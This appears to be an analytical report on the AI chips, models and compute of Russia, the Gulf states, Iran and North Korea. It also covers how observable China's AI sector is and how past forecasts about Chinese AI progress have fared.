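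China's long-term aims, however, have often been very stable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules: Digging For Leverage* (2026) gives the example of tunnel-boring machines, which received support from state research programmes that began in 1986 and 1997. The first Chinese-made machine entered use in 2008, and by 2022 local manufacturers had more than 95% of the domestic market. Foreign acquisitions and technology transfers also helped. In 2017 China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and that goal has outlasted zero-Covid and the campaign against technology companies.

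A forecaster can be fairly confident that in 2030 the Chinese government will still want the country to depend less on foreign chips, even if its rules on buying them change several times before then.

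## Russia, the Gulf monarchies, Iran and North Korea

China can aim to depend less on foreign chips because it has its own chipmakers and AI developers. Russia, the Gulf monarchies, Iran and North Korea get much of their AI from abroad, as hardware, finished models or both.

A country can host frontier AI, use it or build it. It hosts frontier AI if the data centres are on its territory, even when foreigners decide what runs in them. It uses frontier AI if its companies or agencies run the models, either through a foreign service or from downloaded weights. Building frontier AI requires developers who can train such a model themselves, and none of these states has them.

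| | Russia | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Under sanctions; has discussed buying Chinese ones | American, with US approval | Under sanctions | Under sanctions |
| Money | Modest state budget, plus two large companies | Sovereign wealth funds | Short, because of sanctions and war | Partly from stolen cryptocurrency |
| Researchers | Strong, but many have left | Many recruited abroad | Strong universities, but many graduates leave | State-trained programmers and hackers |
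| Models | Its own, below the frontier | Mid-sized ones of their own, and an adapted Chinese one | Adapted open-weight models | No well-known large model |
| Military or police use | Drones, facial recognition | Police data analysis, drones | Facial recognition, hacking | Hacking, drones |

### Russia

Russia's main AI developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, and Yandex's head of AI development conceded in September 2026 that Russia was behind China and the United States, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли* (2026).

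Hardware is a large part of the problem. Sanctions block legal purchases of advanced Western chips. *消失的大国* (2026), published by the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Russian factories can mass-produce only 90- to 180-nanometre chips. Leading chipmakers reached 90 nanometres around 2004. Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for Sber's GigaChat models during Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May, according to a Reuters interview with his deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, cited in Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава*. But China is also short of advanced chips.

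The Russian state's AI budget is also small. The state outlet Ukraina.ru (2026) reports in *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект"* that a national project allocates 70 billion roubles of federal money to AI from 2025 to 2030. That is about $830 million, roughly a ninth of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. The figure excludes Sber's and Yandex's own spending. One official goal for 2030 is to offer people more than 100 public services before they apply for them.

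Russia's national AI strategy, revised in 2024, also sets a target of at least one exaflop of supercomputing power by 2030. Meeting it would take about 15,000 H100s if performance is measured in 64-bit operations, as in supercomputer rankings, but only about 1,000 if it is measured in 16-bit operations. Even with 15,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six months.

Russia's largest model, GigaChat Ultra, seems to be mostly Sber's own work. Vedyakhin said that it has more than 700 billion parameters. Another Sber executive, Anton Frolov, said in CNews' *В России вслед за суверенным Рунетом создадут суверенный ИИ* (2026) that the company trained GigaChat from scratch, without other developers' open architectures. Frolov's claim overstates the model's independence. The version Sber published in late 2025 is close to DeepSeek-V3 in size, with 702 billion parameters, 36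 billion of them active, and it uses DeepSeek's method for compressing the record of earlier text. Still, copying a published design saves much less work than starting from someone else's weights. Outsiders can compare the two models' weights, but they cannot see how much of GigaChat's training data came from other models.

Yandex has relied on foreign models more directly. It disclosed in February 2025 that it had begun training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. T-Bank, another Russian developer, also built its T-Pro models on Qwen. Russian businesses increasingly use Chinese models directly instead of Russian ones. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that businesses like the Chinese models because these are cheaper and can run on domestic servers.

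The Russian government wants more independence than its developers can deliver. A draft law in March 2026 would have required "sovereign" models to be trained only on Russian data, but ministers softened it after large companies objected. Frolov compared doing without English data to shooting oneself in the foot. He also admitted that a model asked to draw Winnie-the-Pooh may produce Disney's bear instead of the Soviet one. According to Dnes.bg, the first AI assistant for civil servants on Russia's official software register runs on open-source tools from American developers.

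Russia is nevertheless trying to export sovereign AI. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control, and a plan to sell the same arrangement to other governments. Vedyakhin says such models may at first be less capable than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's in some areas but will respect traditional values. In a *Berliner Zeitung* article that VPK.name republished in Russian, however, Konstantin Shatalin of Moscow's Higher School of Economics says that Russian models are not yet a good substitute for American and Chinese ones.

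Russia still trains excellent mathematicians, but it has trouble keeping them. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, roughly a tenth of the country's total. Few of them would have been AI researchers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the loss of AI talent. Huxiu describes Russia as training talent for the United States and Britain.

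These shortages matter much less in drones. A strike drone can carry a small computer that recognises vehicles or follows a target its operator has chosen, so that it can finish the attack after jamming cuts the radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. It carried a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson module, a small processor made for robots. Wreckage is good evidence of the drone's parts but weaker evidence of how often it chose its own targets, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to sanctioned parts. Image-recognition models small enough to run on a drone need little compute to train, and the war supplies plenty of video. Russia can therefore be competitive in battlefield AI while its language models are far behind.

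Russian police also have effective AI. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had helped the authorities arrest hundreds of protesters.

### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy and American goodwill. The largest Emirati project is a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025. The project is led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE president's brother. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

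Very little of this is running. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster being built with American partners including OpenAI and Oracle. In August 2026 its builder said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that customers would get them by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's operating capacity as zero in mid-November, but its latest satellite image was a year old, so it could have missed a recent opening.

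Saudi Arabia is pursuing AI through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In October, Humain expanded its Nvidia order to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of those megawatts. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, about 20 times its Nvidia order.

| | Running | Being built or on order | Planned |
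|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati campus | 0 MW listed in November 2026 | 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | 1 GW by about January 2028, 5 GW in all |
| Humain's Nvidia order | – | 14 MW due by the end of 2026 | 70 MW from mid-2027 |
| Humain's data centres | – | 100 MW at Neom, with the builder DataVolt | 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 |
| All Saudi data centres | 467 MW in early 2026 | – | – |
| All Middle Eastern data centres | About 1 GW | 2.2 GW | 12 GW |

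The Saudi total comes from the communications ministry, MCIT, and the regional one from the property firm JLL. Both totals include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest American AI site ran at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, so it used about as much power as all the data centres in the Middle East combined.

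American companies already operate AI chips in the Gulf. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reports that by late 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. The combined total equals about 26,000 H100s. Microsoft received these licences while G42 was still waiting for its own, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

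War has made the plans less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Sources told Reuters they expect the five gigawatts to be spread across the country, with some of the buildings underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). G42 says the project is progressing as planned.

### What the Gulf states control

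The US government decides who in the UAE can buy advanced chips. A July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lets Emirati government agencies buy them without a licence. These agencies include the armed forces but not automatically state-owned companies. Eight American companies can also equip their Emirati sites freely. Only two Emirati companies qualify, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply again.

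The rule does not define what becoming an American company would involve. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the two companies. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position because it has a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. In 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged officials to publish those requirements.

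Washington can't easily take back chips that have arrived, but it can withhold the next generation, and AI chips become outdated within a few years. American operators also limit what host governments can do with the chips. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI uses them. DataVolt's Neom site will export all its computing power, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*. A government that hosts such a site gains income and some influence, but it does not choose which models are trained there.

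Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute is more optimistic. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy by becoming a hard-to-replace part of America's computing network. He may be right about bargaining power, since American companies would also lose if the relationship broke down. His argument is less convincing for AI development, because the Gulf's own models are much further from the frontier than its data centres are.

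The UAE has the better record in training models. In December 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch, along with the training data. The *K2-V2* (2025) technical report says the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached its much larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B was by then more than seven months old and was not at the frontier. In January the university released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model made with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras. MBZUAI (2026) presents it as a milestone for technological sovereignty. The first K2 Think, released four months earlier, was built on a Qwen model.

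Saudi Arabia has gone from training its own Arabic model to commissioning one from a Chinese company. The first ALLaM models, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 2. Humain then trained a 34-billion-parameter version from scratch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. In September 2026 it announced its most capable Arabic model, humain-m3. The text published by GDN Online describes it as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". The model has 428 billion parameters and was trained on more than a trillion extra tokens of Arabic. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports Humain's claim that it averaged 89.37% across seven Arabic tests, higher than the leading American models it was compared with. Those tests measure Arabic, so they do not show that the model is at the frontier in general.

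Saudi Arabia buys American chips and a Chinese model. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for chips, and its ambassador in Washington said in May that the country was "all in on American tech". The UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed in November to use OpenAI's models to plan production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Iran and North Korea

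Iran's known language models are mostly adaptations of foreign ones. In 2024 researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part built Dorna on Llama 3. Both were small. Iranian developers who could download Llama can now download much better Chinese models.

The evidence on hacking comes largely from American companies that monitor their own customers. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini models more than any other government-backed hackers it had identified, to research targets, write phishing messages and produce propaganda. North Korean groups used Gemini to draft job applications for programmers who work abroad under false identities. Google concluded that AI made these groups more productive but had not given them new kinds of attack. That conclusion predates the models that can now attack a small network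 by themselves. Company records also exclude anyone who runs downloaded weights, so they will become less complete as hackers switch to open models.

At home, Iran uses AI to control how women dress. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university to find women without headscarves. Iran's best-known weapons need less AI. The standard Shahed-136 drone flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. Iran has probably affected the Gulf's AI more with ordinary drones and missiles than it could have with AI. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates.

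North Korea publishes some AI research. A 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for the website 38 North found papers on war games that used machine learning and on monitoring nuclear reactors, as well as work with Chinese academics. The papers show what interests the researchers, but not what the army has adopted. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones, but photographs alone cannot confirm that the drones used AI.

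North Korea's use of AI for fraud is better documented. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers who could barely write code had used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at large American companies. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit that February. At $37,500 a chip, that would pay for 40,000 H200s, but the regime would have to find someone willing to smuggle them, then power and connect them without being noticed.

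### What downloads and rented chips could change

Any of these states can get a strong model within days by downloading open weights. Two servers, each with eight H200 chips, have enough memory to hold Kimi K3 and would cost around $600,000 at late-2025 prices. Sanctions that prevent Iran or North Korea from assembling a training cluster may therefore do little to stop a hacking unit from running a model like K3. Two servers could not serve a whole country, which is one reason police and military uses could spread faster than ordinary ones.

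A state that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to a language or a task, but needs newer releases to keep up with the frontier. If China used its proposed export controls to delay open-weight releases, Russia and Iran would fall behind even if nothing changed in either country.

A state that can afford to rent compute can also train a large model quickly, but the model may not reach the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory, released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. By the 6 × N × D formula, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took 15 months later. Yet Falcon was weaker than GPT-4, released six months earlier, while V3 roughly matched a leading American model. DeepSeek had more recent research to learn from, but it also had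 a team that could improve on that research.

The first two buildings at Stargate UAE should hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. The full one-gigawatt site should hold two million, more than Zakaria's estimate for all the chips inside China at the end of 2025. If G42 could use even half of the first phase for its own models, the UAE would no longer lack compute, but OpenAI would have to give up that capacity and Washington would have to accept a new competitor. The UAE would also need several hundred experienced researchers to move to Abu Dhabi.

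Russia has more researchers than the Gulf states but cannot get the chips, and American export rules forbid the Gulf states from passing theirs on. A peace deal in Ukraine that lifted sanctions could change Russia's access within months, though its developers would then have to compete for chips with much richer buyers. A new ruler in a monarchy could also redirect its money or change its alliance, and Jones and Olken's findings suggest that individual leaders matter more in such states. The Emirati companies' deadline in April 2027 will give an earlier indication of how much independence Washington will allow.

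## What outsiders can see, and how their forecasts have fared

Outsiders follow Chinese AI through released models, research papers, company filings, trade data, satellite images and procurement notices. Beijing controls only some of this evidence. Officials can take down a procurement notice, but they cannot edit Malaysia's customs records, stop a satellite from photographing a data centre, or recall model weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

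Since about 2021 the authorities have restricted many of the sources they control. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), published in the CIA's journal, lists the main changes. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) covers government websites and company databases. War on the Rocks describes rules from February 2025 on what people may publish online about the armed forces.

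| Evidence | What China has restricted | What outsiders can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Foreign access to CNKI, the main archive of Chinese papers and theses, in 2023; partly restored in 2024 | Papers that developers publish with their models |
| Company records | Foreign access to the databases Qichacha and Wind, in 2022 and 2023 | Stock exchange filings |
| Court rulings | Courts have put only a fraction online since 2021 | Foreign indictments |
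| Policy documents | Ministries published 88% of top-level documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022 | Five-Year Plans, speeches, state media |
| Trade | Ship positions that Chinese sources supply to global tracking services | Trading partners' customs records |
| Military purchases | The 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are offline | Saved copies and newer notices |

People who can interpret the documents are also scarcer. China expelled 18 reporters from three American newspapers in 2020, and the *New York Times* had 12 correspondents there in 2008 but two in 2024. About 15,000 American students a year went to China in the early 2010s, but only 700 in 2023. Victor points out that conditions for outside observers were far worse in the early 1960s, when the CIA relied on refugees and smuggled newspapers to judge how bad things were inside China. Good reporting is still possible.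 The *Wall Street Journal*, with a much reduced staff, described the Party's plans for its 2022 leadership appointments more accurately than any other major news outlet.

Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad, but only about 10% of the total were deliberately blocked to foreigners. Poor network connections explained most of the other failures. The blocked sites were concentrated in a few provinces and cities, so local officials were probably reacting to general pressure over security rather than following a national plan. One example of that pressure is the State Council's 2022 warning that people could uncover state secrets by combining harmless pieces of published information. Analysts estimate China's stock of AI chips in roughly this way.

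Some of the old methods still work. In 2026 C4ADS traced restricted Nvidia chips by combining Chinese government records with corporate data and Southeast Asian trade records. But officials choose which data to withdraw, so what remains can mislead. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in mid-2023, just after it reached a record 21.3%. When publication resumed in January 2024 with a new method, the rate was 14.9%, and economists disagree about whether that method is better or just hides the problem.

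### Who gains from a stronger or weaker China

A government can also hide strength, as the example of supercomputers shows. Chinese centres stopped submitting results to the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, because of worsening relations with the United States, a scientist told the South China Morning Post. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, believed that China had faster machines than the top American ones but that it feared boasting about them would bring tougher American action, according to Asia Financial. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that a previously unlisted Chinese system entered the ranking in first place in June 2026. Its debut shows that absence from a public list is poor evidence of weakness. It does not prove Dongarra right about the earlier machines, however, and the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI.

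American companies have often had reasons to exaggerate competition from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" while he was seeking billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after a data scandal, he warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

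The claim that China is close behind can support opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for tighter chip controls by citing the danger of China building powerful AI first. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "China is right behind us" while lobbying for permission to sell chips there. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that Huang had warned of a $5.5 billion loss if the sales stopped.

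Supporters of export controls have some reason to make China look weak, because that makes the controls appear to be working. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of American production. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the top of that range is about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is 880,000, more than twice as many. An advocate could cite either estimate in good faith.

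People with a stake in a claim can still be right, so the only way to test it is against what happened later. Altman's claim has held up poorly, since nobody has produced evidence of the project he described. Huang's claim was an exaggeration in 2025, when Huawei's best chip had about a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's.

### Two Cold War mistakes

American intelligence made two famous errors about Soviet weapons, in opposite directions. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave 1953 as the most likely date.

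The analysts had reasoned largely from inputs, particularly uranium. They thought the Soviet Union was short of good ore and would need years to produce enough material. They also did not know how much its spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed on details of its design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Anyone estimating a country's AI progress from its chips could likewise undercount the chips or underestimate what the country can learn from others.

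A decade later, American forecasters overestimated Soviet progress instead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". In August 1960 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The US Air Force projected 200, and the Army and Navy 50. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably about four.

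Soviet industry might have been able to build many more missiles, but Nikita Khrushchev chose not to. The first model was huge and slow to fuel, so he waited for a better one while boasting in public about mass production. The analysts understood Soviet capabilities reasonably well but had a poor idea of what Khrushchev wanted. The US Air Force, which would have received much of the money for new American missiles, had the highest estimate. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against his opponents in the 1960 election.

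### How forecasts about Chinese AI turned out

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The first two dates have passed, and American general-purpose models were still ahead at the end of 2025. His forecast was more accurate for facial recognition, which was one of the most important uses of AI when he spoke and which Chinese companies came to lead. Few people in 2017 expected language models to matter so much, and these needed advanced chips and different kinds of data from facial recognition.

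By 2023 the popular view was that China was years behind. That June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of Chinese language models were overblown, and put the lag at two or three years. In May 2024 Schmidt also thought the United States was two or three years ahead. These estimates may have been fair for the models then available, but they turned out to be wrong as forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a lag of at least two years would have left China without an equal until March 2025 or later. But in December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, a newer model. By then Schmidt had changed his mind again and was saying that China had caught up.

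#### Before DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 suggests that investors had not expected a model like R1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had not expected one either. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that open models would fade as laboratories kept their discoveries secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss. It rates three of his eight major predictions as on track and the rest as open or too early to judge. The miss matters for his account of geopolitics, because the United States could expect a longer lead over China if it kept its methods secret than if its rivals were publishing good models.

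But the *State of AI Report*, an annual review that publishes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later, did predict something like R1. In 2024 it forecast that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* counts this as correct, because R1 scored higher than o1 on two mathematics tests and one programming test. The prediction did not mention China, and R1 came out within about four months of it.

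The next surprise, Kimi K3 in July 2026, was smaller. Axios reported that before K3 appeared, American leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 measured one to five months behind on general tests, though further behind on the hardest mathematics and on cyberattacks. The earlier estimates may have been right when researchers made them, but it was a mistake to treat one model's lag in April as a forecast for the next model in July. The *State of AI Report* had predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. It counted that prediction as correct when K3 took first place on Arena's web development leaderboard, while noting that this was only one kind of task.

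People who follow open models closely were surprised in the same direction. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects wrote in mid-2026 that, given the difference in compute, he would have expected the gap between open and closed models to grow. He still expects it to grow, but thinks Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of 2026. He expects any shortage of money to take another three to nine months to affect the models. DeepSeek's $15 billion round in October does not fit the funding prediction, but smaller companies could still run short.

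#### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China starts pooling its AI chips in 2026. China has 15% of the world's advanced chips, and by 2027 two-thirds of those, or 10% of the world total, are in one national project. The leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total. The group gives this concentration as the main reason China stays only three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's compute.

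By December 2026 there was no public sign of pooling. The scenario's figure for China's total share of the world's compute was close to Zakaria's 14% for the end of 2025, but only if rented chips are included. Ten percent of the world's compute at that time was about two million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Zakaria estimates was inside China. A single project of that size would have needed nearly every AI chip in the country and some abroad.

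The scenario was nevertheless roughly right about the lag. Several tests in 2026 put Chinese models three to six months behind, although some found shorter or longer lags. Chinese companies kept this close without a national project, so the forecast was right partly for the wrong reason. It predicted that China would steal model weights and research secrets, and underestimated how far separate companies could get with good engineering and distillation.

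The pooling forecast in *AI 2027* deserves some allowance, because AI Futures Project described rapid centralisation as a deliberately generous assumption about China, and the scenario gives it until 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. Those results do not cover the pooling, which was not due to begin until 2026.

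#### Huawei's output

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, but fewer in 2026 because it would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory. The forecast assumed no smuggling and projected that CXMT, China's own memory maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C chip uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis put the range at 250,000 to 300,000.

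Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, so output has apparently risen by more than 80% instead of falling by more than 60%, as SemiAnalysis had forecast. The forecast was nearly right about Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch expects only 240,000 of the chips to have. Huawei got round the shortage mainly by giving half of its chips slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered but dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Foreign memory also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis had expected.

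A large fall in chip output would also be hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported orders, though the company has an interest in sounding successful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for its new chip.

Huawei does not publish its production, so this forecast can only be scored against other estimates. Estimates differ even for past years. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, while SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends of all types. Starting from the lower figure would give a very different growth rate.

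Blablová and Rahman's forecast, from July 2025, was less precise and has held up better. They expected China to stay at least one generation behind in AI hardware, and Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places Huawei's 2026 chip between Nvidia's H100 and H200, both older than Nvidia's current designs. A prediction they made in passing, about memory speed, has held up less well. Chinese chips had been improving by 24% a year, against 13% for foreign ones, so they thought the next generation might match foreign chips. They added that controls on memory could prevent this, and Huawei's new chip moves data more slowly than even the H200.

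#### H200 imports

A forecast from early 2026 was that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal imports of roughly half a million H200s would supply about 60% of this, Huawei chips made in China about 25%, and smuggling and illegal foreign production the rest.

Beijing let few H200s into the mainland, and around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong in November, according to the Reuters report cited by Financial Express. The forecast was close or a little low if chips in Hong Kong count as imports, but far too high if only chips that mainland data centres can use count. The forecaster was about right on demand but did not foresee that the Chinese government would hold up delivery.

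The forecast's total may prove more accurate than its components. The forecast was for China to gain about 800,000 H100-equivalents in the year, about 200,000 of them from Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000. Huawei could therefore have made up for the missing H200s, and the total could still fall within the forecast's range, although many of Huawei's chips are poorly suited to training. Other analysts also underestimated Chinese suppliers. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected them to take only about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, but by August James was writing that they had cornered it.

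#### Forecasting groups

Experienced forecasting groups have made few predictions about Chinese AI that can be scored yet. In April 2026, Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, forecast when an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would appear. Its average forecast was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The team later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable, defined as at least 160 points on Epoch AI's index, by March 2027.

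Both predictions were still unresolved in early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on a different index, so the outcome of the second could depend on how the next few Chinese models score on Epoch's index. One result could not show whether 73% was a good estimate. That would take dozens of predictions made with similar confidence, about three-quarters of which should come true if the estimates were good.

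The *State of AI Report* has a longer record, with 69 predictions graded since 2018. It counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Six of the predictions mention China or Chinese organisations. Two were hits, both about technical achievements (a research breakthrough in 2018–19 and the leaderboard in 2026). The other four were misses, about company takeovers, governments blocking takeovers, funding for defence startups, and a trade war over access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers.

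The prediction about chipmakers was premature. It failed because nothing of the kind happened by autumn 2019, but in May 2020 the United States moved to cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The report grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. For example, the "breakthrough" it counted in 2018 was partly the training of a standard image model in four minutes. But it publishes the whole list in advance, so nobody can pick out only the failures afterwards, as critics of famous forecasts tend to do.

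#### Technology, inputs and politics

| Forecast | Made in | Result by December 2026 | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China ahead of the United States by 2025 | 2017 | Wrong for general-purpose models | Technology (language models), then politics (chip controls) |
| China two or three years behind | 2023 | Lag too long | Technology |
| Open models will fade | 2024 | Wrong so far | Technology, and companies' choice to publish |
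| An open model will beat o1 | 2024 | Right | Technology |
| China pools its chips from 2026 | 2025 | No public sign | Politics |
| China three to six months behind | 2025 | About right, with a partly wrong explanation | Technology |
| China a generation behind in hardware | 2025 | Right so far | Inputs |
| Huawei makes fewer chips in 2026 | 2025 | Wrong in total, nearly right for Chinese memory | Inputs, then technology (a new design) |
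| A Chinese model tops a major leaderboard | 2025 | Right for one task | Technology |
| H200s supply 60% of China's new compute | 2026 | Wrong so far on the mainland | Politics |

Technology forecasters have a mixed record, and when they were wrong, they usually underestimated China. The forecasts about inputs were useful even when their main number was wrong. The two forecasts that depended mainly on a decision by Beijing have both failed so far, but two is a small sample, and both also expected the government to make more chips available to leading developers than it has.

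### When a forecast changes what it predicts

After making his 2017 forecast, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, a former member of the commission, was among the officials who later worked on the October 2022 controls. Schmidt helped persuade Washington that there was a race to win, though he did not write the controls.

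The controls then gave Beijing another reason to want its own chips. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Emerging Technology Observatory's study of China's debate over the H200, found that many Chinese commentators accepted that the chip would be useful but feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off at will. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Beijing caused part of that fall by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

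China's ambition to make its own chips predates the export controls. The government started its Big Fund for chips in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weakness. The controls changed customers' incentives. A company like Alibaba had little commercial reason to buy inferior Chinese chips while it could get Nvidia's, but it has a good one now that its supply of Nvidia chips can stop at any time.

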